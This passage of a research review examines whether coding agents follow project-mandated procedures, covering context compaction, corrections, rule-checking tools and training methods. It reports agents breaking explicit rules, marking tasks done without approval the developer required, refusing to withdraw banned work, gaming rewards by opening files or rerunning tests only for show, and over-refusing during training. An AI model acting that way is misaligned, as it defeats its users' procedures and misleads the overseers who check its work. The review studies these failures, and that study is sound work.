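The gap between Chen's 30% and the tiny effect on ProgramBench may partly reflect what agents do without the rule. Chen's tasks request a prohibited action directly, and agents with no policy took that action 47% of the time. On ProgramBench, most agents that haven't already cheated have little reason to start after a particular compaction. Losing a rule does the most damage when the agent would ordinarily do what the rule prohibits or skip what it requires, which is true of many mandated procedures. In Chen's tests,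 compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies but by only 6 points for rules against obviously harmful acts, which models tend to refuse anyway.

The effect in Chen's tests was also larger when summaries were very short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the policies survived and agents violated them in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and violations rose to 28%. A coding harness that allows a detailed summary should have a violation rate closer to 7%, at least after one compaction. After four rounds of compaction, violations in Chen's tests reached 78%.

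### Keeping the rule in the prompt

Chen tested a remedy called constraint pinning. The harness stores the rule separately, leaves it out of the text to be summarized, and reinserts the exact wording after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of similar requests that the policy allowed, compared with 90% when the policy was part of the full history.

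In a smaller test with three models, placing the policy in a system message worked equally well because the harness preserved that message during compaction. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy came from a user instruction and by 33 points when it came from a tool's output. A procedure that the agent reads from docs/migrations.md would come from a tool's output.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole earlier conversation to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and they didn't report whether it helped agents follow the rules. An agent would have no reason to open the file unless it suspected that it had forgotten something.

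Pinning requires a rule that someone can identify and quote, which is easy for a line in AGENTS.md but harder for a preference that emerged over several messages. Chen's test covered only a single tool call immediately after compaction. In McMillan's study, agents often left out the required marker comment even though the rule was in the prompt from the start. Pinning can restore the text of "Run the linter before finishing", but nobody has shown that an agent will still follow that rule forty tool calls later.

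## Does a correction last?

One correction usually gets an agent to add a step it left out, but there is little evidence that the agent will include the step next time. In the experiment most relevant to this question, agents that had fixed a fault repeated it in a new session about as often as agents that had never encountered it. Storing the correction as a rule and checking later work against it reduces repeated violations, although most of that evidence comes from simulated users and tasks outside coding.

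Suppose the agent adds the phone number, declares the task done, and never runs the linter. The user replies, "You didn't run the linter. AGENTS.md requires it." There are four outcomes to look for:

1. The agent apologises or acknowledges the rule.
2. It repairs the present fault by running the linter now.
3. It runs the linter without a reminder after later changes in the same session.
4. It does so in a new session.

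A correction can lead an agent to apologize, repair the mistake, comply later in the same session, and comply in new sessions. An apology is poor evidence of the other three because it takes one sentence and no tool calls. A repair takes one more step, while the correction is still the latest message in the prompt. To comply later in the session, the agent must act on the correction after other work has followed it, and possibly after compaction has removed it from the context. A new session starts without the old conversation, so compliance there usually depends on someone having saved the correction in a file that the harness loads.

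### Repairing the present fault

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* measured the second outcome. After an agent finished a task without any help on the rules, a checker reviewed the run. If the agent had broken the project's rule, it received, in the same session, one message that named the exact clause and asked it to fix the submission. The table shows how many of the corrected runs then complied.

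| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 13 of 14 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 19 |
| Disclose AI assistance | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Withdraw a banned contribution | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Leave a step to a human | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

The paper gives higher figures for the first two rules, 90 to 100% for checks and 55 to 97% for disclosure, because it includes runs that had complied before any correction. Among corrected runs alone, the ranges are 84 to 100% for checks and 44 to 95% for disclosure. Withdrawal was at most 23% whether or not the other runs are included.

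Quoting the same rule in AGENTS.md had barely changed how often agents ran the checks, and GPT-5.3-Codex had still almost always skipped them. But it ran them in all 27 runs where the message pointed out the omission, so it could evidently have run them all along. A check counted even if it failed, so these runs show only that the agent carried out the step, not whether it acted on the results.

Disclosure had a different weak point. GPT-5.3-Codex often added the missing statement but named the wrong company, which the benchmark counted as a violation.

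The checker that gave the feedback had information on which rule applied and whether the agent had broken it. A user would first have to notice the omission, which is hard when the skipped step leaves no trace in the code. Each run also ended after the repair, so the experiment did not measure the third and fourth outcomes.

### Do agents resist undoing their work?

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work, such as running a check or adding a line of disclosure, but resist instructions that undo it, such as withdrawing a patch. The pattern in the table fits this interpretation and held for all four agents.

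But withdrawal also cancels the task the user requested, which could explain the pattern equally well. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban from the start, agents had no work to undo, yet they still declined in only 0 to 10% of runs. Three of the four agents were slightly more willing to withdraw a finished contribution after a correction than to refuse the work beforehand. If attachment to existing work were the main obstacle, one would expect them to be less willing to withdraw than to refuse.

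Agents also readily replace their own code when doing so helps the task. In an experiment described below, they successfully rewrote insecure code in 85.7% of cases after seeing the failing tests. A fairer test of the "undo" reading would ask an agent to remove part of its work without giving up the goal, for example by taking out a forbidden dependency and solving the problem another way. If agents did this readily, the difficulty would be in abandoning the task rather than in undoing work.

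Yang and colleagues also say that more capable models resist withdrawal more. But when they compared two models in the same harness, the counts were 0 of 30 runs and 2 of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the example project, a violation of the linter rule is the easiest to repair. A violation of the database rule is much harder, because the agent would have to reverse a change it has already made and then ask. A violation of the reading rule is harder to repair than it looks. An agent told that it skipped docs/migrations.md can open the file and report that it has now read it, but that only adds to its existing work. To repair the violation, the agent would have to compare its edit with the document and redo the edit where the two disagree. No experiment here tested whether agents do that.

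### A second attempt with the faults listed

OctoBench includes another feedback experiment. Ding and colleagues took Claude Code tasks on which a model had failed some checklist items and added those items to the user's request as explicit constraints. They don't describe continuing the old session, so the model seems to have started the task again with the rules given in advance, rather than having to repair its earlier work.

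| Model | All-items compliance, before and after | Per-item compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 4.6 | 21.4% → 38.2% | 87.1% → 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% → 35.3% | 85.4% → 87.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 34.1% → 44.2% | 85.9% → 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% → 45.6% | 89.0% → 90.6% |

All four models improved, but more than half of their runs still broke at least one rule, even though the request listed the items they had failed before. The scores don't show whether they failed the same items again or new ones.

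Part of the gain may also come from how the tasks were chosen. Agents' results vary from run to run, so if researchers pick tasks because a run went badly, a rerun will tend to go better even without feedback. Ding and colleagues report no such rerun. The percentages are consistent with roughly 120 to 130 runs per model, which would make Claude Opus 4.5's gain nine runs. Ding and colleagues attribute this small gain to deeper logical flaws in the remaining failures, but they didn't test that explanation.

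### What happens in real sessions

Users often correct coding agents in real sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged sessions with coding agents, the most common user type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 5,785 sessions from that collection with 14,789 from another source. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The most common complaint, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. The share was 49.5% in command-line sessions. Some agents kept breaking a rule after repeated objections, for instance by marking tasks as done without the approval the developer had asked for.

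Only 9.3% of the episodes ended in a visible resolution, and 91.5% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the developer. The log shows no resolution when a developer fixes the code by hand, gives up on the point, or accepts the repair without comment, so 9.3% is not the success rate of corrections.

Tang and colleagues also found that problems persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. Forgotten corrections could explain this, but so could harder projects or more demanding developers. The study doesn't track whether the same fault returns after an individual correction, and no published study of real coding sessions seems to report how often that happens.

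### The closest measurement of relapse

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, November 2026) tracked individual security flaws in Python code over time, rather than skipped procedures. The study ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with the same underlying model, Qwen3.6.

Each of 14 sequences began with a task on which all three agents had written code that worked but was insecure. The agent saw which security tests its code had failed and had to fix it. It then did zero, three or six unrelated tasks before getting two more tasks in which the same type of flaw could recur, one a variant of the original problem and the other a different problem. Each later task ran five times in each condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the flaw came back.

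| Condition | Variant of the same problem, after 0, 3 and 6 other tasks | Different problem, after 0, 3 and 6 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| Same session as the fix | 13.9%, 17.1%, 15.4% | 20.0%, 24.0%, 25.1% |
| New session | 35.6%, 35.8%, 30.6% | 21.7%, 18.9%, 17.8% |
| New session, with the agent's own note | 13.9%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 13.9%, 15.6%, 16.7% |

Within a session, the fix cut relapses on the same problem by more than half, and the benefit was still there six tasks later. It did not help with a different problem that had the same flaw. This is plausibly because the repaired code was still in the prompt, where the agent could copy it into a similar function but had less to copy for a different problem.

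In a new session, the benefit almost disappeared. Averaged over all later tasks, the flaw appeared in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% without any earlier fix. The agents had memory features switched on, but none recorded the fix unprompted. When asked to write down what they had learned, they did so in 28 of 36 cases, and the note helped with the same problem as much as staying in the session did. Thirteen of the 28 notes tied the lesson to the particular functions or fields of the original task.

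It is unclear how far this applies to procedures. The agents saw failing tests but never received a rule. A rule that applies to any task, such as "run the linter after every change", might transfer better. In a related test without any earlier fix, relevant security principles in their general, published form lowered the rate of flaws only from 27.5% to 23.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same principle restated for the kind of code at hand lowered it to 16.7%. So a correction that names the situations it covers will probably transfer better than "be more careful" or a remark about one file.

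### Turning a correction into a check

An agent may not act on a correction even when it has access to a saved copy. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) first tested this with 32 very long transcripts from one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and used them to build 19 new tasks containing 29 checks. Six models attempted the tasks with the person's preferences supplied in different ways.

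| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Old corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the task | 70.1% |

In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then delivered work that broke the rule. These failures are the clearest evidence here that the first outcome can occur without the later ones.

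TellOnce, first published in June 2026 and since revised, automates what the last row of the table describes. One example of a correction is "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

1. A language model decides whether the message expresses a lasting requirement. It would ignore "be detailed this time", which covers only the current task.
2. It writes a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Here, the agent must remove temporary files created during the task, and the rule applies whenever a task may create some. The model then compares this with the stored rules, and revises an old one if the new message changes it.
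3. It prepares a check. A program handles simple requirements such as a word limit, and a model judge handles those that need interpretation. A clear rule without a reliable check stays in the prompt as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
4. It tests the check on three to nine invented cases. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the check goes live only if every result agrees.
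5. In later tasks, the software puts the applicable rules in the prompt and checks proposed actions, changed files or the final reply. It can reject an action or ask for up to three revisions.

The main experiment had a learning phase, in which simulated users corrected the agent, and a test phase on new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. It compares TellOnce with Mem0, PGMem (a memory system that organises information about a user as a graph), Zoro (which supplies rules through planning tools), and an agent that had no memory.

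| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Zoro | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 99.3 | 34.7 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 39.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 99.0 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 55.4 | 13.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 57.8 | 12.6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 33.4 | 14.5 |

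TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six rows, and task scores stayed about the same. Its smallest lead, 3 points over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena, is well within the variation between simulated users, but the other leads are large.

Writing better rules produced much of the improvement before any checking. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate fell from 99.8% without memory to 49.8% when it received TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text. Checks and revisions lowered it further to 34.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the text alone lowered the rate only to 84.7%, and checking lowered it by another 16 points. On MemoryArena, checking improved results by at most 3 points for any model.

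### How far can one trust these results?

Neither of these benchmarks measures violations in ordinary coding work. ClawArena asks questions about workspaces whose information changes over time, and the MemoryArena tasks all involve travel planning. Zhou and colleagues used SWE-Together for coding, but they report the quality of the result, not how often agents repeated a fault. Before any feedback on the new task, TellOnce raised the quality score from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the full conversation, the gains were 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol. Agents may have learned something useful from earlier feedback, but the scores can't show whether they stopped skipping required steps.

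The simulated users were language models following three written profiles. In a comparison with real corrections by five AI researchers, the simulator was good at deciding when to object, but its message made the researcher's point in only about two-thirds of cases. Real users may also be vaguer, change their minds, or stop correcting the agent.

Another weakness is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated user, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final violations. The scoring step had no access to the check results, but the model may well make the same mistakes when checking and when scoring. An agent that revises its answer until the check passes would then get a better final score than it should.

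The violation rate covers every applicable preference in the user's profile. The simulated user may never have corrected some of them during the learning phase, so the rate isn't quite a relapse rate either.

### When the saved note is wrong

A lasting record can also preserve a mistake. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that keep notes between chats. A user made a doubtful claim in the first chat, and the researchers checked whether answers in a new chat still relied on it. They tested corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3, in two harnesses.

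When the new chat stayed on the same subject, taking the claim back in conversation lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6% in one harness and from 37.9% to 35.1% in the other. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered the rates somewhat further, to 30.3% and 31.6%. Even after that request, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. These weren't coding tasks, and the differences are only a few points. But if a coding agent has saved a note that the linter is optional, it's worth checking the file to make sure the line is gone.

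### A test for relapse

To test this directly, a researcher could correct an agent once, give it several later chances to repeat the mistake, and record when it first does. The rule has to require a new action each time. "Read docs/migrations.md before editing" works poorly within one session because the document is still in the prompt after the first reading. "Run the linter after every change" works, as does a rule that requires reading a different document for each folder.

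The experimenter would give the agent a series of small changes and wait for it to skip the linter. Half of these runs would then get a correction in fixed wording, and the other half a neutral message such as "continue with the next change". The second group matters because an agent that skipped the step once might have run it next time anyway. The trace shows whether the agent ran the linter after each later change, so no model judge is needed. For occasion k, the relapse rate is:

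```
hₖ   = (runs that first relapse at occasion k)
       / (runs with no relapse before occasion k)

S(K) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_K)
```

S(K) is the share of runs that get through K occasions without a relapse. If the relapse rate were 15% each time, close to what Guo and colleagues found for similar problems in the same session, then

```
S(5) = 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44
```

and more than half of the corrected agents would have skipped the step again by the fifth change. The shape of hₖ would also help with the cause. A rate that climbs from one occasion to the next points to fading. A rate that starts high and then drops suggests that some agents never took up the correction while the rest kept to it.

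Forcing a compaction halfway through some of the runs would show how much the correction's effect depends on it staying in the prompt. Repeating the last few changes in a new session, with and without a saved note, would test the fourth outcome.

A test of whether a correction lasts could draw its later situations from real complaints. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes actions that users objected to in recorded sessions and describes each situation in a sentence beginning with "Whenever", worded to apply unchanged in a different repository. It pairs what the agent did with what would have suited the user, the two behaviours a relapse test has to distinguish.

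## Can models be trained to follow procedures?

Training can change how coding agents work, but there is little evidence that it makes them follow the steps a particular project requires. Most studies report only whether the trained agent solves more tasks. If training worked, it would have an advantage over corrections, saved rules and tools such as TellOnce, which leave the model unchanged. Trained behavior takes up no space in the prompt, and compaction can't remove it.

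### Why rewarding the result may not teach reading

Rewarding runs whose final code passes the tests, as described earlier, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the training signal, called the advantage, as:

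```
Advantage of run i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)
```

A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts the phone-number task eight times and gets a reward of 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. It reads docs/migrations.md first in four runs and skips it in the other four, and three runs in each set pass. The mean reward is 0.75. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, the signals are:

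| | Three passing runs | One failing run | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read the document | +0.25 each | −0.75 | 0 |
| Agent skipped the document | +0.25 each | −0.75 | 0 |

Every action in a run gets the same credit, so a passing run that skipped the document makes skipping slightly more likely. These effects cancel out over many groups of runs, so on average training favours neither reading the document nor skipping it, but chance can push the habit either way in any one group. When the only reward comes at the end of a long run, it is hard to tell which tool calls led to it, a general problem that Zhang and colleagues describe as unsolved.

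If all eight runs in a group pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, describes dropping groups in which every run passes or every run fails. Its training in general tool use checks only the final result and gives no reward for individual steps.

Rewarding the result can still teach a model to read a document if the document affects the result. If all four readers had passed and only two of the four others had, the average signal would have been +0.25 for the readers and −0.25 for the others. Developers could therefore write tests for the rules in a document. But tests wouldn't detect whether an agent had run a linter on code that was already clean, or had asked a person before making a change.

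### Adding a bonus for reading

Now suppose each run that reads the document before its first edit gets an extra 0.2. The mean reward rises to 0.85, and the average signals become:

```
Read:     (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2) / 4 − 0.85 = +0.10
Skipped:  (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.0) / 4 − 0.85 = −0.10
```

Training now favours reading. At least one real system uses similar numbers. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) describes a scientific research agent trained with groups of eight runs and a reward of 0.1 for following its execution protocol, though this "formatting reward" seems to concern the form of the agent's actions and not a user's procedure.

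Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small bonus count for more on easy tasks. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the signals become about ±0.23. If all eight runs pass, the rewards differ only by the bonus, so the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the signals become ±1. The same bonus is then more than four times as strong, unless the developers drop groups in which every run passes, as *Rufus-Air* does.

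Errors in the main reward can also outweigh a small bonus. If the tests wrongly failed one of the three passing readers, the readers' average reward would drop to 0.70, below the others' 0.75, and this group would train the agent to skip the document. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, estimates that faults in the test environment corrupted the verdict on 6 to 7% of samples before the developers fixed them.

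A bonus also can't reinforce a step that the agent never takes. In the contribution-rules experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 2 of 26 runs, even with the rule in its prompt. At that rate, fewer than half of all groups of eight would contain even one compliant run:

```
1 − (24/26)⁸ ≈ 0.47
```

Developers can get around this by first training the model on examples in which the agent takes the step.

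### Teaching a model to act as if it had been reminded

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) combines such examples with a way to make the effect of reminders permanent. OPRD stands for On-Policy Reminder Distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts, so the training covers the mistakes it makes.

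They trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model learns to reproduce 8,000 successful coding runs, token by token.
2. **Instruction following.** It learns in the same way from 2,000 examples in which an agent responds properly to a reminder.
3. **Distillation.** The student and teacher both start as copies of the model from stage 2. The student attempts tasks from a pool of 4,000 without any reminders.

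How the student learns from each attempt then depends on whether its code passes the tests. If the code passes, training makes the student's actions more likely. If it fails, the software writes reminders based on what went wrong and adds them to the teacher's prompt. The teacher goes through the student's run instead of redoing the task and, at each point, gives the probabilities of what it would have produced next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student's own prompt contains no reminders.

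A global reminder summarises up to five failures from the final tests and stays in the teacher's prompt for the whole run. A turn-local reminder responds to one tool result and disappears after the next decision, because advice about one error may be irrelevant or wrong a few steps later. Of the 32 types of turn-local reminder, ten follow fixed rules, such as correcting a nonexistent file path, and a language model determines when the other 22 apply. Two turn-local reminders resemble the rules in the example project: one is to read the failing test before first editing the program, and the other is to run formatting and the most relevant build or test before finishing.

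### The objective

The quantity that training minimises has one part for passing runs and one for failing runs:

```
L = λ₊ × (average L_pass over passing runs)
  + λ₋ × (average L_fail over failing runs)

L_pass = −(1/n) × Σ log p_student(token)
L_fail = (T²/n) × Σ KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

Here n is the number of tokens the agent produced in the run, and the sums over tokens cover all of them. The sum in the last line covers only the 100 possible next tokens v that are most likely under either model. The temperature T flattens or sharpens the probabilities. T and both weights λ equal 1 in the main experiment.

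KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To simplify, suppose that after an edit the student finishes with a probability of 70% and runs a test with a probability of 30%. The reminded teacher has 10% and 90%. Then:

```
KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03
```

The value falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. The formula weights each option by the student's probability of choosing it, so the largest corrections are for options that the student is likely to choose and the reminded teacher is not.

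### Results and ablations

All the models ran in Claude Code without reminders. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks, with the average for each model size.

| Training | 4B: SWE-bench Verified | 4B: SWE-bench Pro | 4B: SWE-bench Multilingual | 4B: average | 9B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.4 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Coding | 53.6 | 25.6 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 47.9 |
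| Coding, instruction following | 55.8 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| Coding, distillation | 58.4 | 28.3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| All three stages | 61.2 | 30.5 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 55.9 |

Distillation added 6.3 points to the smaller model's average and 5.4 to the larger one's. The instruction-following stage seems to help partly by making the teacher more responsive to reminders. When Luo and colleagues inserted reminders into runs on 200 validation tasks, the original 4B model acted on 45.8% of them, compared with 49.3% after coding training and 77.1% after instruction-following training.

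They also counted process errors on those 200 tasks, such as ignoring a tool's error message or expanding a patch without evidence. The original model made 446, the model with coding training made 378, and the final model made 222, about one per task. From the original model to the final one, errors fell by 43 to 58% in each of the four categories.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Luo and colleagues changed one at a time for the 4B model:

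| Version | Average tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.9% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 47.1% |
| Temperature of 0.6 | 46.9% |
| KL weighted by the teacher's probabilities | 46.7% |
| Passing runs weighted four times as much as failing ones | 46.3% |
| Failing runs weighted four times as much as passing ones | 46.0% |
| KL term for passing runs as well | 46.0% |
| No instruction-following stage | 44.3% |

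Replacing the teacher with a copy of the current student four times during training worked better than never replacing it. Keeping the two identical throughout training worked worst.

Most of these differences are small. A score near 60% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking of the closest versions could be due to chance. The findings about the missing stage and the overall gain are more convincing.

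It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reminders. The third stage also trains the student on its own successful runs, and the experiment doesn't test that part alone. When passing runs had four times the weight, the model still solved 46.3% of tasks. The experiment also has no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so it can't show whether the model learns more from reminders than it would from a reward for passing tests.

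### Does OPRD teach compliance?

Luo and colleagues measured errors as well as task success, but not whether the agent followed a user's mandated procedure. The reminders describe good engineering in general. The error counts use the same four categories as the reminders, and the test tasks come from the same collection as most of the training tasks. GPT-5.4 identified the errors that fixed rules couldn't. A fall in these errors shows that the agent learned what it was taught, but not that it would follow a new rule in someone's AGENTS.md.

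The method could even reinforce violations. If the student skips docs/migrations.md and the tests pass, the software produces no reminder, and training makes every action in the run more likely, including the early edit. To teach procedures this way, a team would have to count a run as successful only if it also passed a check of the trace. Skipping the file would then produce a reminder. Luo and colleagues didn't test this version.

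### Process rewards for coding agents

A process reward is a training signal for the steps an agent takes, like the bonus for reading. KAT-Coder-V2.5 is a detailed example from a developer. Its rules fall into three tiers:

- **The task.** The agent gets the full score only if it fixes the bug and all the tests that passed before still pass. This tier has the greatest weight.
- **Engineering discipline.** The agent gets penalties for malformed tool calls, repeated calls in one turn, garbled text or temporary files left behind, even if the code is correct.
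- **Partial progress.** A failed run can still earn something for finding the relevant files or passing some of the tests.

A language model also judges each run for steps that are hard to check with fixed rules. For instance, it marks down an agent that doesn't try to reproduce a bug before changing the code, or doesn't run the relevant existing tests afterwards. The original judge model didn't follow its rubric strictly, so the developers had to train it too, rewarding it for finding real violations and penalizing it for reporting false ones.

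The score for finding files shows how far such a reward can be from compliance. It is an F₂ score, which combines precision P (the share of opened files that are relevant) with recall R (the share of relevant files that the agent opened):

```
F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

Opens both relevant files and eight others:  P = 0.2, R = 1    F₂ ≈ 0.56
Opens one relevant file and nothing else:    P = 1,   R = 0.5  F₂ ≈ 0.56
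```

If both files were mandatory, only the first agent would have complied, yet both agents get the same score. The score also applies only to failed runs, so an agent that solves the task without opening a relevant file is not penalized.

The developers also selected training examples according to the process the agent followed. They removed or gave less weight to runs that passed the tests through shortcuts, and they scored runs on qualities such as exploration and adherence to the repository's conventions. For tasks outside coding, one filter removed runs that hadn't used every mandatory tool. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* claims that the reward system standardises the agent's behaviour, but its evaluation reports only task benchmark scores, such as 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro. It gives no figure for how often the trained model reproduces a bug before fixing it or runs the relevant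 tests.

*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) uses a separate model to score an agent's proposed actions instead of training the agent itself. Dihan and Khan gave points to individual steps in recorded runs for things like opening relevant files, editing the right file, passing tests and not repeating actions. They trained the scoring model on more than 15,000 such steps to predict the score of a proposed action. During a task, the agent proposes several actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted score.

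On 100 tasks with GPT-5 mini, this shortened the average run from 15.2 to 12.2 steps but lowered the success rate from 57% to 51%. The average cost rose from $0.029 to $0.053. The six-point drop in success could be chance, but the predicted scores were nearly the same for solved (0.489) and unsolved (0.482) tasks, so they carried little information about success. Dihan and Khan don't report compliance or how many relevant files the agent opened, so it isn't known whether rewarding file access led to more reading.

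### Rewarding the order of actions

Unlike these two systems, Oderinwale's scoring scheme gives points for doing things in a fixed order. An agent gets 0.10 points for two searches or reads before the first edit, 0.10 for running a test before the first edit, 0.25 for running a test within five steps of an edit, 0.15 for making an edit, and 0.10 for submitting the work, for a maximum of 0.70. It loses 0.15 for five edits in a row and 0.05 for editing without any earlier search or read.

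Oderinwale scored existing traces and trained no model. The results are still a useful warning about what such a reward might teach:

| Agent | Procedure score | Explored before editing | Tested after editing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless with Claude 3.5 | 0.600 | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
| DARS with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.468 | 33% | 86% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.397 | 97% | 18% | 50.7% |
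| GPT-4 | 0.381 | 21% | 85% | 18.0% |
| Claude 4 | 0.345 | 100% | 0% | 59.0% |

Agentless scored highest because its software always runs the same sequence of stages. Claude 4 solved the most tasks but scored lower than GPT-4, which usually edited before exploring. Across all nine agents with a score, the rank correlation between score and tasks solved is only about +0.12. The 0% for testing looks suspicious because the newer Claude models did much of their work through shell commands, and the program may not have recognised some of those as tests. If so, training on this score would penalise the agent for how it ran its tests.

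*AgentLTL* (2026) goes further by training a model to comply and then measuring its compliance. The training uses GRPO, with a reward based on whether the order and content of the tool calls satisfy a set of formal rules. The tasks come from twelve procedural patterns built around simple arithmetic tools, so an agent that follows the steps gets the right answer, and a wrong answer suggests a missed step. The paper reports better compliance even on patterns left out of training. This is encouraging evidence that models can learn to follow procedures, but the tasks are mostly synthetic and every step contributes to the answer, whereas a coding agent can usually fix a bug without reading the required design document.

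### Training on which instruction comes first

Training on the instruction hierarchy, described earlier, goes back to 2024. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Wallace and colleagues formalised an order of priority among the sources of instructions that year. Later methods included marking each source separately in the model's input and training models to ignore commands embedded in data.

Recent versions often use reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the users' requests so that they conflicted with the system prompt, and rewarded the model being trained for following the right source. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They note that models can find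 a shortcut in this training by refusing too much.

Training models to prioritize instructions better could help when someone pressures an agent to break a rule, or when an email contradicts a handbook. It is less useful when an agent skips required preparation. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five priority levels, from the platform's rules down to tool outputs, and states that a model must follow both instructions if they are compatible. The example project's reading rule is compatible with the phone-number request, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

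One idea in this work would suit mandated procedures. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system prompt as a constraint rather than another reward. It trains the model to be as useful to the user as possible while complying well enough, and it adjusts the weight on compliance automatically. If compliance earned a fixed bonus of 0.2, an agent could still come out ahead by skipping any step where doing so gained it more than 0.2. A constraint would keep increasing the penalty for skipping until the agent complied often enough.

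None of these methods trains on the context files of real projects. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) trained a model inside real harnesses, including Claude Code, where its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.4% to 68.2%. These results measure task success, so they don't show whether the model also became better at following a CLAUDE.md file.

### Opening the file to earn the reward

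Rewarding an agent for opening a file can teach it to open files without using them. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which studies research agents, calls this "tool-call hacking". In an example from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an agent calls a search tool and then guesses the answer from its prior knowledge. A coding agent could do the same with docs/migrations.md by printing its first ten lines and then continuing as before. The user's Claude session did something similar when it reread only fragments of a rule file.

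Agents can also game rewards for testing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retrying could run the same test command several times, which might convince a model judge that it was working on the problem. Its remedy is a second set of checks for patterns such as repeated or empty commands. These checks can only subtract points, so the agent can't earn any by gaming them.

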